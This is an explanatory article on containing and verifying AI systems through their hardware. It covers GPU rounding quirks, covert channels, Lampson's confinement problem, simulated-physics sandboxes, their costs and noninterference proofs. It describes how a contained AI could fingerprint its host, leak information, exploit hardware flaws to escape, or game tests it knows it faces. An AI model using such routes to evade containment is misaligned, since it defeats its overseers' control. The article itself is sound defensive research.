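# Containing and verifying AI systems through the hardware they run on

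## What it means to control an AI through its hardware

Hardware-level control of artificial intelligence refers to proposals for making AI systems safer by acting on the machines that run them. An AI system is a program, and a program does nothing until a machine runs it. That machine, physical or simulated, is the program's computing substrate. Most work on AI safety concerns the program, including how developers train it, what they tell it to do, and how they test its answers. Hardware-level proposals mostly leave the program alone and change the substrate, with one of two aims. Containment limits what a program can learn from and do to the world outside its machine, except through permitted inputs and outputs. Verification gives an outside party evidence about which computation a machine did or did not run.

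Both aims require someone to know what the machine really does, which is harder than it sounds. A single small calculation shows why.

### One multiplication, from program to physics

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, spends most of its effort multiplying tables of numbers (matrices) and adding up the products. Suppose that one entry in one table calls for this sum:

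2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001

The right answer is −0.000001. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this sum to examine the multiplication units in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

The top layer is the program, where a researcher writes one line of code that multiplies matrix A by matrix B and adds matrix C. Library code then cuts the matrices into blocks the chip can handle. Multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices takes 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 operations on a unit that produces a 32 × 32 block and sums eight products per entry in each operation. One layer down, the operating system divides memory and processor time among programs and passes the work to the GPU through a driver, which is software for that family of chips.

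The next layer is the instruction set, the list of commands that a processor accepts. There is more software below it, although many programmers treat it as the lowest layer. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* documents PTX, a language for an idealised processor, which a compiler turns into a further set of instructions for the real one. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that on the recent Blackwell chips, a single PTX multiply instruction becomes different machine instructions depending on the precision of the numbers.

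The circuit on AMD's CDNA3 chips forms the two large products, 2²² and −2²², which cancel and leave −0.000001. To add that small number, it aligns every term with the largest product and keeps only 24 binary places below it, so the smallest step it can represent is 2²²⁻²⁴ = 2⁻² = 0.25. Because −0.000001 lies between −0.25 and 0 and the circuit rounds down, it returns −0.25. Instructions that round towards zero or to the nearest value return 0.0.

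Neither result breaks a published rule, because none exists. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes NVIDIA's 2020 documentation, which leaves the order of addition and the rounding in its matrix units "unspecified". Xie and colleagues found the rule for each chip by feeding the chip carefully chosen numbers and studying the outputs.

Below the circuit are logic gates, which combine ones and zeros, and below the gates are transistors, which act as electrical switches. Pallickara notes in lecture slides for a computer science course that machine language "is also an abstraction" until chips, gates and switches physically implement it. At the lowest level, a wire carries only a voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* explains the convention engineers use to represent ones and zeros as voltages. A voltage below one threshold counts as 0, and a voltage above a second,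 higher threshold counts as 1. The range between them is a "forbidden zone", where the designers don't guarantee how the circuit will behave. They also hold outputs to tighter limits than inputs, so that a valid 0 stays valid despite ordinary electrical noise on the wire.

Each layer is a simplified description of the one below, and this simplification makes it possible to write software. But containment and verification are claims about the whole stack, and they fail where a description leaves out something that matters. A program that does the sum above and gets −0.25 has an unintended clue about which company made its chip. Information can also leak out through this kind of gap. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US signals intelligence agency, recounts how a Bell laboratory researcher during the Second World War found that an instrument across the room could pick up electrical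 activity from a cipher machine that revealed the messages it was enciphering. Nobody had broken the cipher, but the description of the machine as a cipher left out the radio waves it gave off.

The clue about the chip came through an inward channel, an unintended path by which facts about the outside reach a contained program. The cipher machine had an outward channel, an unintended path by which a contained program affects or informs the outside. A permitted output is whatever the operators have decided to let out, such as a move in a board game or an answer on a screen. Blocking unintended channels doesn't change how a permitted output affects the people who read it. Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, which uses an older name for containment, therefore treats keeping an AI from acting on the world and keeping it from persuading people to let it out as separate problems.

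### Isolating, simulating and recording

Operators can isolate the physical hardware by disconnecting it from the network (an "air gap"), giving the AI its own processors and memory, and shielding the room. Dedicated processors matter because many hidden channels arise when two programs share a machine and can affect each other's speed. According to lecture slides from Portland State University, resource sharing is the root problem, and the risk grows as systems share more efficiently.

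Another approach puts a simulated machine between the program and the hardware. The real machine is called the host, and the simulated machine, or the program running on it, is called the guest. The two common ways to do this differ a good deal as means of containment.

An emulator is a program that reproduces one machine, the guest, on another, the host, by carrying out each guest instruction as a series of host instructions. Xie and colleagues wrote one for the multiplication units alone, in about 2,800 lines of Python. When set to imitate the AMD chip, it should return −0.25 even on an ordinary laptop. A virtual machine also presents the guest with what looks like a complete computer, but it runs most of the guest's instructions directly on the host's processor. A layer called the hypervisor decides which hardware the guest can reach. A guest with direct use of an AMD GPU would get −0.25,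 and might get 0.0 after its operators moved it to a different chip. An emulator can therefore hide the host's quirks from the guest, many of which a virtual machine would pass through, but it runs more slowly because software does the work of a circuit.

Some proposals go further than emulation by encoding the program in a simulated physical process, or by encrypting the computation so that the machine works on data it cannot decrypt.

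The remaining approach is to have the hardware record what it ran. Some processors can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software they have loaded. An auditor can also repeat part of a computation elsewhere and compare the results. This comparison can fail even when nobody cheated, because different chips can carry out the same arithmetic differently. An honest operator might report −0.25 where the auditor's chip gives 0.0. The auditor therefore needs determinism across machines, meaning that the same program and inputs always give exactly the same result on any of them. *Hawkeye* (2026) works towards this by reconstructing the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Ampere chips in three stages: multiplication at extra precision, addition in groups with the surplus digits cut off, and a final reduction to the output format. An auditor who knows the exact rule could in principle reproduce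 the operator's number on other hardware.

Every approach relies on some parts working correctly, and the guarantee is void if they don't. Together these parts are called the trusted computing base. For a virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor, the processor, the devices' built-in software and usually the GPU driver. The GPU driver is a lot of code to trust. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of talk slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, quotes a former NVIDIA driver developer who estimated in 2015 that the driver had one to two million lines of code for dealing with the hardware, plus about a million more for each programming interface it supported.

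### Who is the adversary?

People who propose hardware controls have two different threats in mind, and a measure that helps with one can be useless against the other.

In the first case, an honest operator does not trust its own AI. The operator owns the building where the AI runs. The AI is the adversary, and it can act only through the instructions it executes and the outputs it produces. A laboratory testing a new model with unknown abilities is in this position.

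In the other case, outsiders do not trust the operator. A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model larger than the law allows, or one government may want to check another's compliance with a treaty. The adversary is now the operator, which owns the host and so has far more power than a program running inside it. The operator can open the case, attach instruments, swap chips and choose which machines the inspectors visit.

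A perfectly sealed data centre would contain an AI, but it wouldn't let outsiders verify what the company runs inside. An accurate attestation can establish that a dangerous model is running, but it doesn't stop the model from getting out. Containment and verification can even conflict, because verification needs information to leave the machine, and every new permitted output is another channel to guard.

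### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of containing a program is much older than the worry about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Even if the service cannot access anything it should not, it may harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the data to the service's owner. This distinction is close to the modern one between verification and containment. Lampson also noted that the customer can complain about wrong results but will generally see no sign of a leak, a difference that still affects what evidence is available today.

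He called the second harm the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use files or other memory that an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is meant to produce, such as the bill for its work, where it could hide a few extra bits. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example was the load the service places on a shared computer.

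The simplest remedy is total isolation, where a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical because every program depends on the supervisor, the core of the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The trusted supervisor is an early form of the trusted computing base. To deal with the bill and the system load, he proposed that the customer decide in advance everything the service puts into those channels, and that the supervisor enforce this, slowing the service down if necessary.

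Lampson acknowledged two weaknesses in this approach. Designers have to list the channels before they can block them, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement may also require a lot of resources. Steven Lipner addressed this second problem in 1975. Slides from Purdue University summarise his reply as saying that system designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones brings a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, since users still have a sense of time outside the system.

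Lampson's customer cared only about what got out. With an AI under test, what gets in matters as well.

### What a container for AI has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) asks how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks. It argues that a system that knows it is being tested will likely want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. It adds that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

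Their standard is that developers should be able to treat the AI's operation as a series of "pure, deterministic function calls", meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs and nothing else happens. The paper derives six requirements from this standard, and the MIRI slides put another, about which code may run, at the head of the list:

- The machine runs only the code that the developers want, where they want it.
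- Nothing gets in or out by an unintended route. Cutting off the internet is the obvious part. The requirement also covers radio interference, deleted files still on a disk and anything that survives from one test to the next.
- Logs and debugging tools show the computation that took place, whatever the AI might prefer to show.
- Tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down, work reliably. The AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
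- A rerun on the same inputs gives the same result, with all randomness coming from a known starting number.
- Developers can restore the hardware to a clean state after a test, so the AI must never be able to rewrite the software built into its devices.
- Experiments that share hardware, or that run at the same time, cannot pass information to each other.

An air gap helps with the second of these but does little for the rest, so Babcock and colleagues rejected it as a complete answer. They knew of no software in 2016 that met all their requirements, and proposed layering different mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. GPUs worried them in particular because these chips shared memory with the host and lacked the protections that ordinary processors have.

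In their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reported that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The finding concerns the products of that time, but it explains why the researchers had modest aims for containment. They called it "not a long-term solution" and wanted to use it to test systems until developers could make them safe in other ways.

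### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about hardware control rest on mathematical proofs, laboratory findings about real hardware, prototypes, tests of verification methods, records of deployed systems, and general arguments.

A proof covers every possible input, which no experiment can do, but it applies to a mathematical model of the machine. If the model's author assumed that the circuit rounds to the nearest value, even a flawless proof will be wrong about the AMD chip, which doesn't round that way.

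In laboratory tests on real chips, by contrast, one result of −0.25 is enough to refute the assumption about rounding, but any number of matching results leaves room for an exception. Xie and colleagues compared their emulator with the hardware on more than a million random sets of matrices per instruction and found agreement to the last bit, apart from some codes that stand for "not a number". *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports a similar comparison on ten million random input vectors. These are large tests by normal standards, but one entry of the AMD calculation takes sixteen 16-bit numbers and one 32-bit number, 288 bits in all, which allows 2²⁸⁸ inputs, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶. A million matrix sets, with 1,024 entries each, cover about a billion of them. Such tests are very reassuring for everyday numerical work, but less so against an adversary who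 can search for an input on which the chip and the emulator differ.

A prototype shows that a design can be built, roughly how much it costs, and roughly how much it slows computation. How confident we can be that the design would survive a determined attack depends on who has tried to break it. Tests of verification methods are similarly limited, because they measure error rates only for the kinds of cheating that the testers thought to include.

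Records of incidents and working systems are the only evidence that reflects the combined effects of tired staff, wrong settings and commercial pressure. They undercount failures because, as Lampson argued, a successful leak may leave no trace. Researchers can use general arguments to identify failures that nobody has yet looked for, as Lampson did in 1973, but not to estimate how often those failures will happen.

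## Running a program inside a simulated physical process

An emulator imitates a processor, which engineers designed to run programs. Many processes not designed for this can also run programs, such as balls bouncing off walls or a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. An operator could therefore simulate such a process, build a computer inside the simulation, and run an AI on that computer, so that the AI's code never runs directly on the host.

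### The embedding condition

Suppose that f is the function a program computes and x is an input. An encoder E turns x into a starting state of the process, E(x). A law T takes that state one step forward, and Tᵗ stands for t such steps. A decoder D reads an answer out of the final state. The process runs the program if, for every input x,

D(Tᵗ(E(x))) = f(x)

An encoding that meets this condition is called an embedding. In a simulation, the state is a block of data in the host's memory, and T is a routine that the host runs t times. E and D are ordinary programs that run on the host, outside the simulated process.

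### A gate made from two billiard balls

*Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) describes a computer made of idealised balls that bounce without losing energy. Fredkin and Toffoli were interested in computers that waste no heat, but their design is also one of the clearest examples of an embedding.

The balls move on a square grid, one grid unit per time step. Each has a radius of 1/√2 units, which Fredkin and Toffoli chose so that the centres sit on grid points at every whole-number time, even after two balls collide at right angles. A ball at a given point and time counts as 1, and an empty point counts as 0.

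A logic gate is a place where two paths cross. One ball may enter at a point P and another at a point Q, so there are two input bits, p and q. A ball that arrives alone goes straight through. If both arrive, they collide and knock each other onto two different paths. That makes four possible exits, here labelled K, L, M and N, and four steps later the balls are in these places:

| p | q | What happens | Exits that hold a ball |
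|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No ball enters | None |
| 0 | 1 | The ball from Q goes straight through | L |
| 1 | 0 | The ball from P goes straight through | M |
| 1 | 1 | The two balls collide | K and N |

This one collision can add two bits. E places a ball at P if the first bit is 1 and a ball at Q if the second is 1. T is the motion of the balls, and t is 4. D sets the twos digit to 1 if there is a ball at K, and the ones digit to 1 if there is a ball at L or M. For 1 + 1, the balls collide and leave through K and N, so D outputs 10, which is two in binary. For 0 + 1, the single ball leaves through L, so D outputs 01. The condition holds for all four inputs.

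The decoder did a small part of the computation there by combining L and M. No arrangement of mirrors can move this step into the balls by steering both paths into one, because a ball on the merged path could have come from either side. The law is reversible, so two different pasts never lead to the same present. Three more gates let the balls combine L and M instead. The first outputs a ball only if L is empty. The second combines that output with M to give a ball only if L and M are both empty. The third inverts that result, giving a ball if there was one at L or M.

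### From one gate to a computer

If a ball always enters at Q, so that q is always 1, exit L holds a ball exactly when p is 0, which is NOT, and exits K and N each hold a copy of p. When both inputs can vary, K gives AND. Engineers can build any logic circuit from AND, NOT and copying, provided the balls reach the right place at the right time. Fredkin and Toffoli routed the balls with fixed mirrors, which can turn a path, shift it sideways, delay a ball by any number of steps, or let two paths cross without disturbing each other. Memory needs no new part, since a signal traveling around a loop stores a bit.

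In this design the mirrors are the hardware, and the starting positions of the balls are the software and the data. The balls follow the same rules as molecules in the standard model of a gas, and the mirrors correspond to the walls of the container. A gas in a container of the right shape, started in exactly the right way, would therefore work as a general-purpose computer.

Embedding a computation adds overhead even in this ideal world. Fredkin and Toffoli took an ordinary adder for a single stream of bits, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and replaced its parts one for one with reversible ones. The new circuit was five times slower, needed a supply of constant inputs, and produced a stream of leftover bits. When they designed the adder directly for reversible logic, it needed only a seventh as many of these extra input and output lines. They also found a general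 way to clear the leftover bits by computing the answer, copying it, and then running the same circuit in reverse until everything except the copy has returned to its initial state.

They did not try to settle whether small errors in the balls' positions would grow until the results became meaningless. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the machine, but a simulation avoids them because the positions are whole numbers. The host can work out each collision with a simple logical operation and never has to round.

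### Other processes that can compute

Theorists usually require a process to do more than implement logic circuits, which have a fixed size. Their standard is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A process is Turing-complete if, with the right encoding, it can reproduce what any Turing machine does.

The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Life is a cellular automaton, a system in which every cell follows the same local rule. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2014) credits Berlekamp, Conway and Guy with proving in 1982 that Life is Turing-complete. Their construction uses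 gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, to carry and process information much as the balls do. Soon afterwards, Norman Margolus turned the billiard-ball computer into a cellular automaton in which each ball is a pair of particles moving along the same line.

Matthew Cook later proved the same result for a much simpler system called Rule 110, a single row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell will be 1 at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. This rule fits in a table of eight entries, yet it can carry out any computation a computer can, provided the input is encoded as suitable moving patterns.

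Other proofs concern continuous processes. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) reduces Fredkin and Toffoli's machine to one particle bouncing between fixed walls in a plane, and proves that this is still capable of universal computation. The particle can store memory only in its position and direction, so a larger memory requires more digits of precision in those few numbers, with a gigabyte taking about eight billion binary digits.

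Fluids have attracted more work. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) studies steady solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In a steady flow the pattern of currents never changes, and a speck drifting in it acts as the computer. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) explains how such constructions encode a problem. The Turing machine and its input determine the speck's starting point, and a chosen output determines a target region. The speck enters that region if and only if the machine halts with that output. Turing proved that no general method can predict whether a machine will halt, so none can predict whether the speck will enter its target region.

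The 2020 result used a three-dimensional sphere with a specially adapted way of measuring distance. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) gives a second construction in ordinary flat space, and the plane version still works under small disturbances if they fade fast enough with distance. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, where the evolution of the whole fluid performs the computation. The paper can only bound the number of dimensions of the fluid's space, at roughly 10³⁵.

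These proofs establish that the embeddings exist but leave open whether anyone could use one. Smooth processes have a particular drawback for a sandbox because the host can't store an exact real number. It has to round, and the way it rounds becomes part of the simulated physics. A fluid simulated on the AMD chip that returned −0.25 where other chips returned 0.0 would have slightly different currents. Cells that are either 0 or 1 don't need rounding, so they avoid this problem.

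### Physical universality

All of these embeddings need specially prepared input. A Life computer can add two numbers if they arrive as streams of gliders, but it may be unable to do anything with an arbitrary clump of cells in its path. In 2010 Dominik Janzing proposed a stricter standard, physical universality, which requires that machinery inside the simulated world be able to do anything to any part of that world.

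Let f be any transformation of the contents of a finite region of the grid, such as rotating a 5 × 5 square by 90 degrees. The automaton is physically universal if, for every such region and f, there is an arrangement M of the cells outside the region and a number of steps t such that running the law for t steps changes any starting pattern P in the region to f(P). M may depend on f, but it must work for every P. The condition no longer involves an encoder or decoder, because the computation acts directly on the cells.

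Life fails this test because a single live cell surrounded by dead ones disappears in one step, and after that no machine outside the region can determine that it was there. Any other law that destroys information in this way also fails. Margolus's automaton is reversible, but it fails too, because its particles can form walls that nothing can penetrate, move or destroy.

Schaeffer found a physically universal law. His grid updates in blocks of 2 × 2 cells, and in each block the contents of opposite corners swap unless exactly three of the four cells are occupied. Particles therefore travel diagonally and rarely affect each other. Any finite collection of them eventually separates into four clouds, which makes the proof possible. The machine outside the region catches every particle as the clouds arrive and works backwards to compute the region's original contents. It then computes f and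 sends in new particles, timed to converge on the region and form the result. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) achieves the same with a single row of cells and particles of two speeds.

A physically universal cellular automaton need not be Turing-complete. Schaeffer's automaton can run any logic circuit of fixed size, but it cannot run an arbitrary Turing machine from a finite start. Aaronson points out in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, a blog post with the same title as Schaeffer's paper, that the drifting clouds prevent a finite number of particles from computing for ever. Conway's Game of Life, by contrast, is Turing-complete but not physically universal. Aaronson also called Schaeffer's construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise".

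Someone building a container should probably want a simulated physics that fails Janzing's test for physical universality. As Salo and Törmä stress, a physically universal world has no separate class of machine parts, so for any machine, a larger one can take it apart. No processor there is safe from tampering. The indestructible walls in Margolus's automaton, which make it fail the test, would let an operator seal off the simulated processor from anything the program builds.

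The forum post *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes the kind of behavior an operator would be guarding against. In it, a computer inside a world like Life controls two glider guns (patterns that fire streams of gliders) and can use them to build things. Depending on its goal, the computer might construct sensors, fill the grid with copies of some pattern, or wipe out everything including itself. None of this would harm the host, but if the program rewrites the simulated processor, the decoder no longer reads the output of the program that the operator meant to test.

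### Why the encoder and decoder have to be cheap

An old objection to the idea of a process running a program is that the condition is too easy to meet. Fredkin and Toffoli conceded that any arrangement of objects following physical laws performs some computation, since "it certainly computes its own future state". The philosopher Hilary Putnam went much further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states). He reasoned that the rock passes through one physical state after another, and we can label those states as the successive steps of any program we like.

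The embedding condition as it stands has the same weakness. For any reversible law T and any function f, E can assign a different starting state to each input. Because T is reversible, the states are still different after t steps. D can then be a table that lists, for each final state, the value of f for the input that led there. With this E and D, the condition holds for every input, even if T does nothing.

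The size of the table shows that the rock contributed nothing to the computation. For multiplying two 16-bit numbers, the table has 2³² entries, about 4.3 billion, and someone had to do all those multiplications to fill it in.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that implementing a program takes more than passing through a suitable sequence of states once. The object must also be one that would have gone through the right states if the input had been different, and separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. The embedding condition covers the first requirement because it must hold "for every input x". For engineering purposes, it is mostly enough to add two restrictions on E and D. The designer must fix them before anyone chooses the input, and they must take little computation compared with f.

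There is no agreed limit on how much computation E and D may do, but a reasonable rule for an AI model is that E may write the model into the starting state once, using computation proportional to the model's size. After that, the work that E and D do should grow only with the length of the question and the answer. The billiard-ball adder meets this rule because its decoder performs a single OR. In a physically universal automaton, the decoder only reads the cells.

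Where the computation happens is more than a question of definition for containment, because E and D run on the host. Any part of the AI's computation that they perform happens outside the sandbox. If the decoder is very sophisticated, the sandbox may contain only the simulated physical process while the AI itself runs on the host.

### The simulated machine as a sandbox

Sandboxing by physical simulation is the proposal to use such an embedding as a container. The operator builds a computer inside the simulated process and loads the AI onto it. The host only applies T repeatedly. The AI's processor, memory and operating system exist only as patterns in the simulation's data.

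Suppose the AI discovers a design error in its processor that lets it write to memory it isn't supposed to reach. On real hardware, that memory might belong to the hypervisor, and the AI could take over the host. In the simulation, the memory is part of the same grid and the host keeps applying the same rule to it, so the AI gains control only of a simulated object. To get any further, it needs a second flaw, either in the routine that applies T or in the real machine underneath.

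The routine can be very small. Life's rule depends on nine cells, so a complete table of it has 2⁹ = 512 entries. The table for Schaeffer's 2 × 2 blocks needs only 16. A programmer can check either table by hand. By comparison, Xie and colleagues wrote about 2,800 lines of code to emulate only the multiplication units of a GPU. The routine can also visit the cells in the same order and do the same amount of work at each one, whatever they contain. The AI then has hardly any influence over what the host does from moment to moment, whereas an ordinary emulator executes different code depending on which instruction the guest issues.

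The host's processor, memory, operating system and compiler remain in the trusted computing base, along with E and D. A hardware fault in the host can break the simulated law even if the routine has no errors.

Versions of the idea have circulated on internet forums for years. In *Boxing an AI?*, tailcalled (2015) suggested placing an AI in a sufficiently advanced game without telling it so, on the theory that it wouldn't try to leave a box it didn't know about. A commenter on the post, dxu, proposed a more specific version in which the developers would implement the AI in the Game of Life, never interact with it, and limit the host's computing power. If the AI began to improve itself, the whole simulated world would run more slowly as seen from outside, giving the developers plenty of time to switch it off. The AI wouldn't notice, because its thoughts would slow down at the same rate.

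Dxu meant this proposal to be concrete but not practical. Another commenter, Transfuturist, objected that an AI that had known only Life would be useless, and that a Life board complex enough to hold anything interesting would be far too large to run.

The complaint about usefulness applies only to dxu's version, in which nothing goes in or out. In general, E can carry a question about the real world into the simulation, and D can carry the answer out. But this gives up the secrecy tailcalled relied on, and how much an embedded program could learn about its host from such questions is a separate problem. Nothing restricts what the answer contains, either, so D will deliver a persuasive lie or harmful code to whoever reads it. An operator who also wants to keep the host from reading the computation needs encryption, which is a rival method with different drawbacks.

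The forum post *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* suggests "program checking" to ensure that nothing violates the physics of the simulated world. The billiard-ball model would suit this well because balls never appear or disappear, so the host can count them after every step and stop if the total changes. Counting catches a fault that deletes a ball, but not one that moves a ball to the wrong place. To catch a misplaced ball, the host could run the law backwards and check that it returns to the original state, which roughly doubles the work. The Game of Life allows neither check, because live cells come and go and its law cannot run in reverse.

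*virtual models of virtual ais in virtual worlds* has the AI do the checking. A correctly running simulation has no random bit flips, so if one occurs, the real world must be interfering with the program. The post describes an AI whose goals lead it to turn itself off as soon as it detects such interference. This could be a useful extra layer, but it works only if the developers succeeded in giving the AI those goals, and containment is meant to protect them if they failed.

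### Which level to simulate

Designers can place the boundary between the real and the simulated at several depths. The shallowest option is to run an ordinary emulator on the host, which keeps flaws in the AI's operating system and drivers inside the simulation. But the emulator has a lot of code, and any error in how it handles an instruction is a flaw in software running on the host.

One level down, the host simulates the processor's logic gates. It keeps a list of gates and the wires between them, and works out each gate's output from its inputs. The processor's design is now data in this list, so an error in the design also stays inside the simulation. The host's remaining code is a short loop that treats every gate alike. A wrong entry in the list could point outside the simulation's memory, but the operator writes the list before the AI starts and can check it once.

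Simulating transistors means calculating voltages and currents over many tiny intervals of time. The simulation then includes electrical effects that a gate simulation leaves out, such as memory cells disturbing their neighbours, to the extent that the simulator's equations describe them. A laboratory might use such a simulation to test whether an AI would exploit these effects. But it looks like a worse barrier than a gate simulation, because the code is longer and the equations use rounded numbers, so the host's arithmetic again affects the simulated world.

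In a cellular automaton, the wiring is part of the pattern too, so the host needs only the cells and the rule. This leaves the least code to trust, but the improvement over simulating gates is modest because a gate loop is already short enough for a person to read in full. The automaton also takes much more computation to run.

### What it costs

How much each level slows an AI down depends on assumptions, and the ones here are round numbers for illustration. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the model has ten billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, and uses each one once per token. That takes 10¹⁰ multiply-adds per token, each a multiplication and an addition. Suppose also that a multiply-add takes 2,000 gates. This is plausible for 16-bit whole numbers, because schoolbook multiplication creates 16 × 16 = 256 partial products,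 and adding them takes several gates for each. Finally, suppose the host can perform 10¹⁵ elementary updates per second.

At gate level, one token takes

10¹⁰ × 2,000 = 2 × 10¹³ updates, or 0.02 seconds.

If a gate in a cellular automaton needs a million cell updates, the same token takes

2 × 10¹³ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁹ updates, or 20,000 seconds, which is about 5.6 hours.

The table's figure for an instruction emulator is based on an assumed ten host operations per multiply-add. Its figure for transistors is based on an assumed four transistors per gate, with each transistor simulated over 1,000 time intervals at 100 operations per interval.

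| Level | Updates per multiply-add | Time per token | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Gates | 2,000 | 0.02 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Transistors | 8 × 10⁸ | 2.2 hours | 46 days |
| Cellular automaton | 2 × 10⁹ | 5.6 hours | 116 days |

On these figures, a gate simulation is slow but usable, while an automaton is practical only for the smallest programs. A faster host would speed up all four levels equally. The operator would need a million times as much hardware to run the automaton as fast as the gates.

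The automaton's figure is also optimistic because it counts only the cells doing computation. The model's weights must also be stored on the grid. At 16 bits each, they come to 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, and Aaronson refers to "thousands or millions of cells" for each bit in a computer of this kind. Even at a thousand cells per bit, the grid has 1.6 × 10¹⁴ cells and takes up 20 terabytes. The host needs 0.16 seconds to update every cell once. A square grid of that size would be about 12.6 million cells on each side, and no signal in Life can travel faster than one cell per step. A signal would therefore take around 23 days of real time to cross the grid, and a token would probably need many crossings.

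A simulator could save computation by skipping regions where nothing is happening, but the host's running time would then depend on what the AI does, which is the kind of covert channel that worried Lampson. The simulator would also no longer be a few lines that anyone can check. Gate simulations involve a milder version of this tradeoff. The operator can keep the weights in an ordinary block of the host's memory and simulate only the arithmetic, but the code that fetches the weights then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

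Choosing a better law for the simulated physics would save far more time than using a faster host. Nobody designed Life for computing, and its gates are large arrangements of gliders. Fredkin and Toffoli's collision takes four steps, so it would take 400 updates if it occupied a patch of 10 × 10 cells. With mirrors and delays included, each gate might take 10,000 updates. One token would then take 200 seconds, and a 500-token answer a little over a day, not counting the time spent updating the stored weights.

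## What can be proved about a program in a sealed simulation

Slowing a model down this much makes sense only if the simulation guarantees something. An operator would like a guarantee that a program inside it can learn nothing about the machine outside and can affect the outside only through its answer. Computer scientists worked out how to state such claims precisely long before anyone wanted to apply them to AI.

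### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called noninterference. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the second sees later. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a formal version that is easy to apply to a container.

Rushby's computer has a finite number of states and starts in state s₀. Several parties send it actions, one at a time, and each action returns an output and may change the state. A policy lists which parties may influence which others. Write run(s₀, α) for the state after a sequence of actions α. Write purge(α, v) for what remains of α after deleting every action by a party that may not influence party v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a by v,

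output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

In other words, v gets the same output whether or not the forbidden actions ever happened.

Suppose the outside world has one action, "tick", and a guest program has one action, "read", which returns the value of a counter. If the counter starts at 0 and each tick adds one, the guest reads 2 after two ticks, but 0 if the ticks are purged. The outputs differ, so the counter is an inward channel. If the counter goes up only when the guest acts, like the virtual clock that Lipner considered in 1975, purging the ticks does not change what the guest reads, and the machine passes.

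No single run could have exposed the bad counter, because a reading of 2 looks wrong only when compared with the 0. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* argues more generally that simply outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture a security property, and that the usual step-by-step methods for turning a design into a working system tend not to preserve such properties. A proof about a simulator's design may therefore not hold for the compiled program or the chip that runs it.

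Checking the definition directly would mean comparing outputs for every possible history. Rushby proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces this with three conditions on single steps. The prover first decides which states of the machine look alike to v, and then shows that:

- an action by v returns the same output from any two states that look alike to v;
- if two states look alike to v, they still look alike after the same action;
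- an action by a party that may not influence v leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to v as before.

If every single step satisfies these conditions, induction on the length of the history extends the result to all histories.

The simulated grids of the previous section easily meet all three conditions. Let two states of the host look alike to the guest if they hold the same grid. Everything the guest can read is in the grid, so the first condition holds. The law T computes the next grid from the current one alone, so the second holds. Network traffic, the time of day and other programs on the host do not change the grid, so the third holds. The outside world therefore does not interfere with the guest, provided that the host applies T correctly and nothing else writes to the grid.

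The outward direction is harder, because a guest that cannot influence the outside at all cannot answer a question. Rushby mainly studies a kind of policy that fits this case better, in which one party may influence another only through a named intermediary. His example is an encryption controller that receives readable messages and sends them to a network. Message text may cross only through the encryption unit, and address headers only through a bypass. In a container for AI, the intermediary is the decoder, or whatever program inspects the answer before a person reads it. Rushby treats what the intermediaries must do as a separate problem.

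### Why a correct calculation gives away nothing about its host

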